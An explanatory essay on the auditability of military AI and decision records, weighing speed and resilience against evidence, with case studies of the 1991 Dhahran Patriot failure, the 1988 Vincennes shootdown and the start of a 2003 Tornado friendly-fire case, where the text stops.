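# Auditability and responsiveness in military AI built for speed and resilience

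## What auditability means for fast and resilient military AI

Auditability in military artificial intelligence is how well an authorised reviewer can establish afterwards what a system did, on what information, and under whose authority. The reviewer might be an investigating officer, a military lawyer, an accident board or a court. Armed forces use AI to find and rank targets, steer drones and help aim air-defence missiles, and they value responsiveness and resilience in it. Responsiveness is how quickly a system and its operators turn new information into action. Resilience is the ability to keep working when the enemy jams communications or when sensors and components are damaged or lost.

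Building military AI for speed or resilience can leave investigators with less evidence. So can tight budgets, vague contracts, official secrecy and delay. Officers, engineers and scholars disagree about how much each factor is to blame. Much of their disagreement concerns the decision record, which consists of the stored inputs, options, scores, software version, human actions and authority behind one decision.

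### Auditing, explaining and publishing

A model that nobody can explain may still be fairly easy to audit. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three properties. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why, including what the output means to the user. Auditability depends mostly on knowing what happened, but it also requires knowing who was in charge.

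Suppose a log shows that at 14:02 an image model gave a lorry in a particular video frame a score of 0.87 for being a missile launcher. An investigator can check the frame, the time and the score even if no one can say which features of the picture produced that score. Other systems give a fluent explanation but store nothing to test it against. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 essay on automated decisions in space and missile defence, rules out explanations that a second model generates after the event, because they are plausible rather than true.

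The most direct check a good record allows is replay, which means running the same software version on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs detailed enough for replay are still inadequate for judging a decision, because they don't show whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, or whether the conditions for a human override had arisen. This matters a great deal in targeting, because a model that mislabels a bus as a launcher will normally do so again on replay, and the matching output proves only that the log is accurate.

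Auditability is also different from public transparency. If an air force keeps a complete record of a strike but shows it only to five people with security clearances, its system is highly auditable but opaque to the public. An army can publish long statements of principle about AI and still keep no usable record of any single attack.

Defence engineers do not always distinguish between these ideas. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses "traceability" to cover explanation, general understanding of the system, monitoring, auditing and logging. That usage suits a list of design principles but is too broad for an investigation, where the logs may be intact and the explanation missing.

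Auditability is also a matter of degree. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes testing whether a documented chain links each factor behind a robot's decision to a specific sensor reading. A second, partial measure covers decisions for which only some of the chain exists. Wartime investigators will probably use the partial measure most of the time.

### From sensor to strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into a four-phase targeting cycle. Commanders first set goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Next, a unit finds and strikes the target. Finally, analysts assess the effect. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back.

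In an invented example of this sequence, a surveillance drone films the same lorry under some trees. An image model labels it a missile launcher with a confidence of 0.87. A second program compares it with other candidates in the sector, ranks it first and proposes an attack drone as the weapon. An officer looks at the image and the score, checks a list of protected sites, and approves the strike. The attack drone hits the lorry.

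A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. If the software applies a rule instead of waiting for approval, the result is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same equipment can be either. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator.

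Investigators have to look for the human decision in different places depending on whether the system was decision support or an autonomous weapon. With decision support, somebody approved the particular strike, and investigators can ask what that person saw and weighed. On Blanchard and Bruun's account, an autonomous weapon takes a general decision that people made in advance about types of target and applies it to a particular object during the attack. Because nobody approved that particular target, investigators have to go back to whoever defined the target profile and whoever released the weapon, possibly months earlier and in another organisation.

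*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes what goes missing when each system in a chain logs separately: which systems contributed to the decision, how their outputs were combined, and what the arrangement between them specified. In the lorry case, the image model's log would show 0.87 and the ranking program's log would show first place, but neither would necessarily show whether the ranking program used that 0.87 or a score from an earlier pass.

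### What speed does to the record

Militaries want speed because they are competing with opponents. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports that Rupert Jones, a British major general, told a panel on the ethics of autonomous warfare that commanders are racing an adversary to make better and quicker decisions, and that an enemy who decides faster, even imperfectly, will probably gain the momentum. When the software works, the gains in speed are large. According to The Space Review, the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that Palantir builds for the US military, can cut the time from sensor to weapon from hours to minutes.

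Human reasons are the part of the record most vulnerable to that compression. An officer who has half a minute instead of an hour can press a button but has no time to write a paragraph on why the lorry looked like a launcher, so the log will hold only a name and a time. The officer may also have had no reasons to record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight breaks down when people stay in the process but move too fast for real scrutiny, lack the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over verification. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London who spoke on the same panel as Jones, said that people are more inclined to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it and cannot form a full picture of their own. Psychologists call this deference automation bias.

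Even if every record is perfect, there may be too many to review. If a headquarters' software produced 500 recommendations a day and each took half an hour to examine properly, reviewing them all would take 250 hours a day, or more than thirty full-time reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Most forces would examine a sample, or only the strikes that drew complaints.

Storage raises a similar difficulty. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a design for controlling when autonomous software agents may act, acknowledges that keeping a full record of every attempt may be impractical when attempts come very fast. It allows sampling if the system still logs every halt and every switch between executing and halting, and if the samples are enough to rebuild the chain of authority for any moment. That is reasonable for office software, but with weapons it could leave no full record of an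 unremarkable attack in the middle of a run of attacks, even though somebody will later want to investigate that attack.

Militaries also face pressure to drop any step that adds delay. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, wrote in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" should be removed, and it creates a monthly board with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy does not call for an end to logging, but the board could waive a record-keeping rule that rests only on department policy.

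A later presidential memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also requires faster adoption and makes "assurance" and "accountability" policy pillars alongside it. The memorandum requires testing and validation, and its definition of a controllable system includes the ability to monitor operation and outcomes, but it does not specify what a system must record about an individual decision.

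Soldiers in a hurry can bypass official systems. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes "shadow" adoption, in which units use commercial tools without approval. These tools do not generate the metadata investigators would need. She cites a precedent from Ukraine, where soldiers used WhatsApp and Telegram for tactical coordination because the apps were convenient. This fragmented the record of their communications.

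### What resilience does to the record

NIST counts a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or maintain its functions under change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. In war, the most common adverse event is a lost radio link. One reason armed forces want autonomous weapons is disconnected operation, meaning operation without a working link to headquarters or an operator. Blanchard and Bruun note that a weapon that needs no constant link can go where the enemy blocks communications. But the link also carries evidence (video, position data and the operator's commands) to a place where it is likely to survive. Without the link, the only copy may be inside the vehicle.

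Fallback modes make it harder to tell whether a person or the software made a decision. A system that loses one sensor may continue with the others or switch to a simpler rule, and an air-defence crew facing too many incoming missiles may switch from manual to automatic fire. These are sound ways to keep fighting, but a reviewer who does not know which mode was in force at launch could blame an officer for a choice the software made, or the reverse.

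Updating software in the field is also a form of resilience, since it lets a force adapt faster than its enemy. Kreps gives the example of Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders. While units were fighting, its developers updated the live system in days rather than months. If nobody keeps the version that ran on the day of a disputed strike, an investigator can't replay what the system did. The investigator can only run newer software on the old inputs, and would learn little about the original error if the output differed.

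Combat can destroy evidence even when everyone involved is diligent. An attack drone that detonates on its target destroys its own memory, and a missile that hits a radar post may destroy the recorder beside it. But resilience can also help investigators. A force that spreads copies of its maps and orders across several vehicles, so that the unit survives the loss of one, can spread copies of its logs in the same way.

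### Three ways for evidence to be missing

An investigator may find no evidence for any of three reasons. The evidence may never have existed. In the lorry case, for example, the ranking program might have discarded every candidate except the winner. The evidence may have been lost because the vehicle burned or the storage overwrote itself after a week. Or it may be intact on a classified server or with a contractor, but the people asking for it have no right to see it. Outsiders can find it impossible to tell which of these happened, because a ministry that declines to answer questions about a strike does not reveal whether it has the evidence.

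Unrecorded events, lost records and inaccessible records need different remedies. If a system does not record an event, only a change in its design will fix that. Sturdier storage or earlier copying prevents loss. Access depends on law and policy, and better engineering does little to improve it.

The causes of a gap in the evidence also need to be separated. If a slower system, or one with a working link, would have left the investigator with the evidence, then speed or resilience is partly responsible. If the evidence would have been missing even from a slow system with perfect communications, the cause is cost, specification, secrecy or delay.

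A false record is harder to classify, because the file looks complete even though the true account was never recorded. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) recounts research on how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most respondents who reported a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries. Requiring more paperwork does not prevent this and may encourage it.

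### A yardstick for the decision record

The Space Review essay proposes that a record contain at least three items: the state the system observed, with the confidence it assigned; the options available, with their scores; and the model version in use when the system acted. The essay deals mainly with software that allocates satellite bandwidth, imagery and interceptors in a crisis, but the list applies readily to targeting.

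The list should include human action and authority as a fourth item, because the three proposed records describe the machine, and in a decision-support system a person makes the final choice. The essay makes a similar point elsewhere. It says that logs rarely show under what authority a system acted, and it proposes that contracts require this information. The table applies all four items to the invented strike.

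| Item | What the record would hold | What a reviewer cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state and confidence | The video frame, its time, the label "missile launcher", the score of 0.87 | Whether the decision was poor, or the information behind it |
| Options and scores | The other candidates in the sector and their rankings | Whether a better choice was available |
| Model version | The exact image model and ranking program, with their thresholds | Whether a replay tests the software that actually ran |
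| Human action and authority | Who approved, when, what the screen showed, under which order | Who answers for the strike, and whether that person could have stopped it |

Kreps similarly proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry uniform metadata: timestamps, model versions, thresholds and supporting evidence. Her list does not mention the rejected alternatives, which investigators also need because they cannot tell whether a ranking was reasonable if they see only the chosen target.

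### Whether scrutiny must cost speed

Many soldiers and defence executives believe that scrutiny makes military AI slower and less robust, and that an enemy who forgoes it will win. Keith Dear, who runs Fujitsu's Centre for Cognitive and Advanced Technologies, compared future warfare to stock trading, which is already too fast for people. He told the panel in Computer Weekly that keeping someone in the loop as war speeds up is "a choice to lose". Logging also has physical drawbacks. A recorder adds weight and uses power, which shortens a small drone's range, and a drone that transmits its logs can give away its position.

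Schwarz argues that the purpose of these systems is to take people further out of the loop. She therefore considers the conflict with meaningful human control "intractable" and sees it as a reason for extreme caution. Nicholas Carroll, writing in the Australian defence journal The Forge in February 2026, wants systems that log and explain their decisions, even if they perform somewhat worse as a result.

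The opposing view is that most of the supposed trade-off between auditability and speed or resilience does not exist. The Space Review essay calls the missing records "a specification gap rather than a limit of the technology". Vendors build to the requirements they receive, and if those don't mention logs, nobody choosing between bids will give credit for better ones. American procurement rules offer some support for this view. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through a scenario in which a programme buys AI for targeting under the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. The programme manager must follow the department's responsible AI policy, but the pathway has no dedicated document for human oversight and no fixed check, before development begins in earnest, that the design makes such oversight technically possible.

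*Brain API* (2026), a paper on civilian control software for AI agents, reports a small experiment comparing two kinds of record against six audit questions. An auditor could answer two of them from the ordinary log of a checker that admits or rejects one proposed action at a time. A full decision record was enough to answer all six and to derive the choice again without the original inputs. The designers were testing their own product on questions that suit it, so the result should be discounted somewhat. However, two of the questions that the ordinary log left unanswered concerned alternatives, which a checker of that kind never receives. No logging setting could have recovered them, so the designers had to specify a program that compares options.

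Kreps adds that records make forces better at fighting, because commanders without them cannot diagnose mistakes, refine tactics or apply lessons. If she is right, a force that removes logging to gain a few seconds will repeat its errors, so removing it looks like a poor choice even to someone who cares only about winning.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Dear objects to a person approving each engagement, whereas the essay calls for a record that software writes automatically. A force could accept everything Dear says, remove the person, and still require the record, which it would need more because there would be no officer to question.

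The specification argument is therefore persuasive for the observed state, the options and the model version, although the essay gives no measurements of the time or storage needed to record them. It is much weaker for the reasons behind human decisions. A better log can show that an officer had thirty seconds and what was on the screen, but it cannot record a judgement that the officer had no time to form. Records may also be lost in combat. A contract can require a drone to store its decision record, but the record is likely to be destroyed with the drone unless a copy is transmitted before impact.

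## Dhahran, 1991: commanders leave the data recorders off

On 25 February 1991, three days before the Gulf War ended, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 98 other people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. The Patriot air-defence battery guarding the Dhahran air base did not fire. It had been running for more than four days. Patriot has also fired when it should not have, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, linked it to the loss of two allied warplanes in the 2003 Iraq war.

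*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), traced the Dhahran failure to a software fault. Engineers had written every rule Patriot used to track targets, and the system used no machine learning. But its commanders, like users of newer systems, had to decide whether to record what the system did, because they thought recording might stop it working.

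### A clock error that grew by the hour

Patriot's designers expected it to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

When the radar picked up an object that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and then examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and continued to track it. Examining only the gate saved a lot of processing on a computer designed in the 1970s, but it worked only if the gate was in the right place.

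The computer placed the gate using the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. Its internal clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after one hour the count was 36,000. To get the time in seconds for the prediction, the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth.

Computers store fractions in binary, where one tenth has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. Patriot's registers, which held numbers during calculations, were only 24 bits long. If one bit holds the sign and the other 23 hold the fraction, the stored value of a tenth is about 0.0999999046, or roughly 0.000000095 too small. That error is negligible for one tick of the clock, but the clock ticked 288,000 times in eight hours and 3.6 million times in 100 hours. Multiplying the number of ticks by the error in each reproduces GAO's figures for the clock error.

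| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift equals the clock error times the target's speed, about 2,000 metres per second in these figures. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more. The shift reached that level after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had run for five times as long, so its radar searched the wrong area and it never engaged the missile. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

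GAO's investigators established all this without a recording from the battery. They read the assembly-language programs and selected machine instructions, and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. The error depended only on the code and the running time, so anyone who had both could calculate it afterwards.

### The warning from Israel

No army had used Patriot against Scuds before, and the US Army was learning how Scuds behaved during the war itself. GAO judged that recorded data would have been more useful for this than crews' experience. It found that American batteries had supplied none because Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders had decided not to use portable ones, which they believed could cause an unexpected shutdown.

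Israeli commanders used recorders on the batteries they controlled and gave the data to the US Army. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. The Army confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the time it took to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

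The US Army therefore had the evidence it needed two weeks before the Scud struck, and the missing American recorders cannot alone explain the 28 deaths. Officials assumed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other crews did not run Patriot for eight hours or more at a time. They never used the data to work out when a battery would stop tracking altogether, although the calculation is simple. A gate that shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours will shift by 50 per cent in twenty. The message of 21 February did not define a very long run time, because officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to fail. One likely reason, reported in *Scud War, Round Three* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992), is that Patriot's designers had expected crews to move the computers and shut them down for maintenance every 14 hours.

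American recordings might still have helped. They would have shown that batteries in Saudi Arabia were running for days on end, contrary to what officials in Huntsville believed, although a telephone call to the batteries could have shown this too. The recordings might also have exposed the fault earlier. The corrected software reached Dhahran 15 days after Huntsville received the first Israeli data. If equivalent data had arrived on 9 February instead of 11 February, the same schedule would have delivered the software on 24 February, one day before the attack.

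The episode is good evidence for Kreps's argument that records make forces better at fighting. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so it could adapt quickly once it knew what was wrong. Once its programmers had the Israeli data, they needed only five days to correct a flaw that could disable a battery.

### How many Scuds did Patriot destroy?

The lack of recordings also left unsettled a dispute over how many Scuds Patriot intercepted. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which makes Patriot, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). The Army then lowered its official success rate from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues,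 who had served on a panel that the American Physical Society appointed to examine the technical arguments, set out this sequence in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999).

Even the number of engagements is uncertain. Sullivan and colleagues put it at about 44, while the Army told Congress that Patriots had attacked 51 Scuds. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), the physicists George Lewis and Theodore Postol, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted roughly 47 and noted that digital recorders had captured only three of them, or about 6 per cent. All the recordings appear to come from Israel. Hildreth's study for the Congressional Research Service, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), lists the physical evidence the Army used. The only mission recording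 tapes it includes are from Tel Aviv, dated 9, 11 and 19 February.

Elsewhere, the crew had to press a button to print what the radar was tracking at that moment, and they seldom did so under missile attack. Hildreth found printouts for only about a fifth of the engagements in which the Army claimed to have destroyed a warhead, and only one of those printouts showed a Patriot detonating on its target.

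The Army filled the gaps with weaker material. One of its two main sources was a spreadsheet that a training command had compiled from telephone calls to keep its own staff informed. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, reported that in several entries crews claimed to have destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other source was a draft study of damage on the ground, based on one engineer's work during 24 days in Saudi Arabia. He reached the sites days or weeks after each impact, often after someone had filled the crater and removed the debris. The study covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and it assumed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead wherever nobody had reported damage, even though some units had never looked for any.

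Patriot's computer produced one automatic indicator of success, but it was misleading. The House Committee on Government Operations explained in *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* that the computer could detect only that an interceptor had exploded near the point where the target should have been. It would log a "probable kill" even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. A battery that accurately stored these signals would therefore have ended up with an inflated record of success.

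GAO reviewed the evidence again in a September 1992 report, *Operation Desert Storm: Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. It found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. According to the House committee, Army officials had testified at a hearing five months earlier that they knew Patriot had succeeded but lacked scientific proof, and that they had collected what data they could in a war rather than on a test range.

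### Evidence from television cameras

With so few recordings from the batteries, the physicists Lewis and Postol turned to footage that television crews had shot, often from hotel roofs. The footage was relevant to slightly more than half of the engagements. A standard video camera took 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel up to about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap between the Patriot's fireball and the Scud was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. They found no destroyed warheads in the 27 to 29 engagements they could score.

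Sullivan and colleagues calculated that the Army's success rate of 59 per cent in 44 engagements allows only 18 failures. Lewis and Postol counted at least 26, so the Army's rate would be wrong even if every engagement the cameras missed had been a success.

GAO did not accept the videos as proof. In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), it reported that experts in universities, industry and government considered the cameras too slow and the pictures too flat to determine how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. Patriot tests use cameras that take 120 to 250 frames a second. Defenders of the system later argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Lewis and Postol had defined success in a way that virtually guaranteed a finding of failure.

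The critics have the stronger case. A slow camera makes it hard to measure a miss of ten metres, but it matters much less for a miss of several hundred, and Sullivan and colleagues found that the scoring method allowed for the limits of the film. GAO had relied on interviews and did no technical review of the videos. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Some doubt remains because the panel did not measure the tapes itself, and one of its members questioned whether the bright object in the pictures was always the warhead.

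Full recordings from every battery would have narrowed the dispute considerably but not ended it. Hildreth warned that tracking data alone cannot prove that a Patriot destroyed a warhead. However, radar data can show a Scud slowing sharply amid fresh debris just after an interceptor explodes, and GAO counted such data as part of its strong evidence. Secrecy has also kept the question open, because the Army classified its scores for individual engagements and outsiders could not compare them with the films. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to make that comparison if given access to the secret data, but the Pentagon declined, replying that another independent review would add little.

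### Was the fear of a shutdown justified?

A battery that shut down unexpectedly during an engagement could not have restarted before the Scud hit. A restart took at least 60 seconds, and Lewis and Postol note that an engagement typically lasted about 25 seconds from the first Patriot launch to the Scud's impact. Patriot's computer was also old, and the Army was changing its software every few weeks. Commanders therefore had some reason to distrust any extra device plugged into the computer.

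But nobody seems to have shown that the recorders caused shutdowns. GAO reported only that commanders believed this could happen, and Sullivan and colleagues wrote that crews left recorders off "apparently out of concern" about malfunctions. Neither account mentions a test or an incident in which a recorder stopped a battery. Israeli crews ran recorders in combat and obtained usable data, which is evidence against the fear, though a handful of recordings from late in the war can't rule out a rare fault.

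The Army had five months to test the belief, between sending the first Patriots to Saudi Arabia in August 1990 and the start of the air campaign on 17 January 1991. Engineers could have run a recorder for several days on a battery that was not under threat, or on equipment at home. This would also have shown how well Patriot itself held up under continuous running. The Army did not test that until after the war.

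The commanders left the portable recorders off for the sake of resilience, because they wanted the batteries to keep working. They gave up the evidence to reduce a risk they had not measured. Patriot's lack of a built-in recorder is better explained by the buyer not having required one. Sullivan and colleagues point out that many air-defence radars had recorders as standard equipment, so the technology was available. A recorder that could receive data from the battery but send nothing back would have answered much of the commanders' objection.

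Patriot apparently acquired a recorder in a 1995 upgrade. *The Patriot Missile System's Transformation* (2025), a brief history by the Norwegian air-defence website Norsk Luftvern, lists an "optical disk recording capability" among the upgrade's features. Sullivan and colleagues wanted people as well as equipment. They recommended that the Army consider posting technical staff to units with complex new weapons, with the separate job of collecting and preserving data, because operators in combat will always have something more urgent to do. The case for such a post is strong, since recorders were already available in 1991 but nobody in the American batteries was responsible for making sure they ran.

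## Aircraft shot down in error: the Persian Gulf in 1988, Iraq in 2003 and Kuwait in 2026

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship kept a detailed electronic record of the mistake, whereas the American Patriot batteries used in the Gulf War less than three years later had no recorders.

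The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar, computers and missiles. It tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew, but it did not identify types of aircraft. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key, so Aegis was acting as a decision-support system.

### Vincennes: what the crew reported and what Aegis recorded

Rogers and his crew had seven minutes and five seconds between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his two guns jammed, and at one point the ship heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots.

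Early in the flight, a crewman challenged the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. He saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. In the last half-minute or so before Rogers fired, another crewman, the tactical information coordinator, reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending.

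Aegis was recording throughout. Immediately afterwards, the Navy sent the tapes by hand, under a documented chain of custody, to its weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia. Engineers there extracted the airliner's position and movement for each second, its transponder signals, and the data messages between ships. They could also reconstruct every button press at the command consoles and what the operators' read-outs had displayed.

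The table compares the crew's reports with the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and with the investigation's findings. The crew's figure for speed comes from *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command. Crowe's statements come from the Los Angeles Times (1988) and its later comparison, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

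| | Crew's reports | Crowe's first account | Investigation's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Falling by 1,000 feet a mile | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet at impact |
| Speed | 450 knots and rising | About 450 knots | About 380 knots shortly before impact |
| Route | Off its route, turning to attack | Outside the air corridor | Inside the 20-mile-wide corridor |
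| Transponder | Military code of an F-14 | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | Civilian code only |

The discrepancy in height matters most, because an aircraft that climbs steadily as it approaches does not look like one beginning an attack run. The true speed would not have cleared the aircraft, because Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots. Crowe later called the aircraft's position in the corridor a peripheral point, since an attacker might fly there to disguise itself.

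General George Crist reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. He noted that the tapes directly contradicted the situation report Vincennes had sent to its headquarters after the engagement. The coordinator, Rogers's main adviser on air threats, passed on the reports of a descent without checking the read-out in front of him, which would have shown a steady climb.

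The tapes also showed that the Pentagon's public account was wrong. Crowe gave that account on the day of the shooting, before anyone had analysed the data. Fogarty submitted his report on 28 July. In August, the Los Angeles Times article *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* reported that, according to officials, the ship's equipment had apparently worked properly and crewmen under stress had misread it. Crowe endorsed Fogarty's report, contradicting his earlier statements, and the defense secretary approved it on 19 August, 47 days after the shooting.

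The Navy had an interest in the result, so some caution is reasonable. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis. Staff from the Aegis programme office also helped Fogarty interpret the tapes. However, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft with its own radar, and its data also showed the aircraft climbing. Cox adds that the captain of Sides judged the contact to be an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

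Aegis automatically recorded its radar data while the crew fought, so investigators had this part of the evidence despite the speed of the engagement. The Patriot crews of 1991 had to press a button to preserve their radar data.

### The reassigned track number

One explanation for why the crew believed a climbing aircraft was descending concerns the numbers that computers give to radar contacts. Ships that share data need a single number for each aircraft, so that two crews looking at the same object do not count it twice. Cox writes that Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number he knew for the approaching aircraft, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots.

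That answer was correct, but it described a different aircraft. Vincennes and Sides had both been tracking the airliner, and the computer had combined their tracks under the number Sides used, 4131. It had then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was over the Gulf of Oman, descending towards its aircraft carrier.

Fogarty's inquiry settled on stress as the explanation instead. Because the witnesses' accounts did not match the tapes, Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Their analysis suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure of what is happening rejects information that does not fit. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 and told the inquiry that he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind his superiors of it.

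In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded data statistically with the witnesses' recollections and interviewed Rogers. Her results supported his argument that the crew had confused two aircraft, and she judged that stress mattered less than the inquiry had concluded.

The track number explains the single reply Cox describes very well, but it accounts less convincingly for everything the coordinator reported. He testified that he announced a descent when the aircraft was 11 miles away, again at 9 and possibly also at 10. Those distances fit the airliner, not a jet over the Gulf of Oman. He could have combined the range of one aircraft with the height of another, or one mistaken reply could have set off the expectation that the psychiatrist and physiologist described. Both explanations may be partly right.

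The button presses on the tapes should have helped to test this, since they could show whether an operator had called up 4474. But Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake" and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the data. The tracks were accurate, but they did not settle which aircraft each person was talking about. A decision record for a shared display therefore needs to include every change of track number and the number that each operator asked for.

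### What the tapes could not show

The tapes did not show where the F-14 report began. Several people in the operations room remembered hearing it from the compartment that handled intercepted signals, but the staff there denied making it. The military code appeared once or possibly twice on a separate IFF unit, and never on the ship's main radar system. The operator had pointed that unit at Bandar Abbas, and its search window did not follow the airliner automatically as it flew away. The unit may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there, with the weather carrying the signal unusually far, but Crist accepted that nobody could verify this.

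Recorded data also could not show how much the reports of a descent influenced Rogers. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it independently. Crist thought the last report from Rogers's adviser might have been pivotal. Crowe, working from the same file, doubted that this report alone had settled the matter. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many.

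Other evidence was in Iran. Fogarty asked through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, but had not received them when he submitted his report. This left a large gap in the account. Vincennes had repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio, but Cox writes that nobody will ever know whether the pilot heard the warnings or realised they were meant for him.

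Some of what the investigators knew stayed secret. Cox reports that the Navy at first withheld that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the gunboats. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, and he later publicly admitted that this was wrong. The released copies also differ. One omits paragraph 8 of Crowe's endorsement, while another Department of Defense copy includes it. In that paragraph, Crowe recommends withdrawing an administrative censure of an officer whose name is redacted.

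The record was still useful to the Navy. Crowe and the defense secretary watched a partial reconstruction of the engagement on an Aegis mock-up. Crowe concluded that captains needed a better way to separate crucial information from the rest. The ship's large screens could not display height in real time, and he recommended adding an indication of whether a contact was climbing or descending.

### A Tornado and a battery without its communications equipment

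In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, killing both crew members. They were returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun their descent to Ali Al Salem air base. The battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

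An RAF Board of Inquiry examined the case, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The Board identified eight contributory factors. Several concerned how Patriot and its crews were prepared to react:

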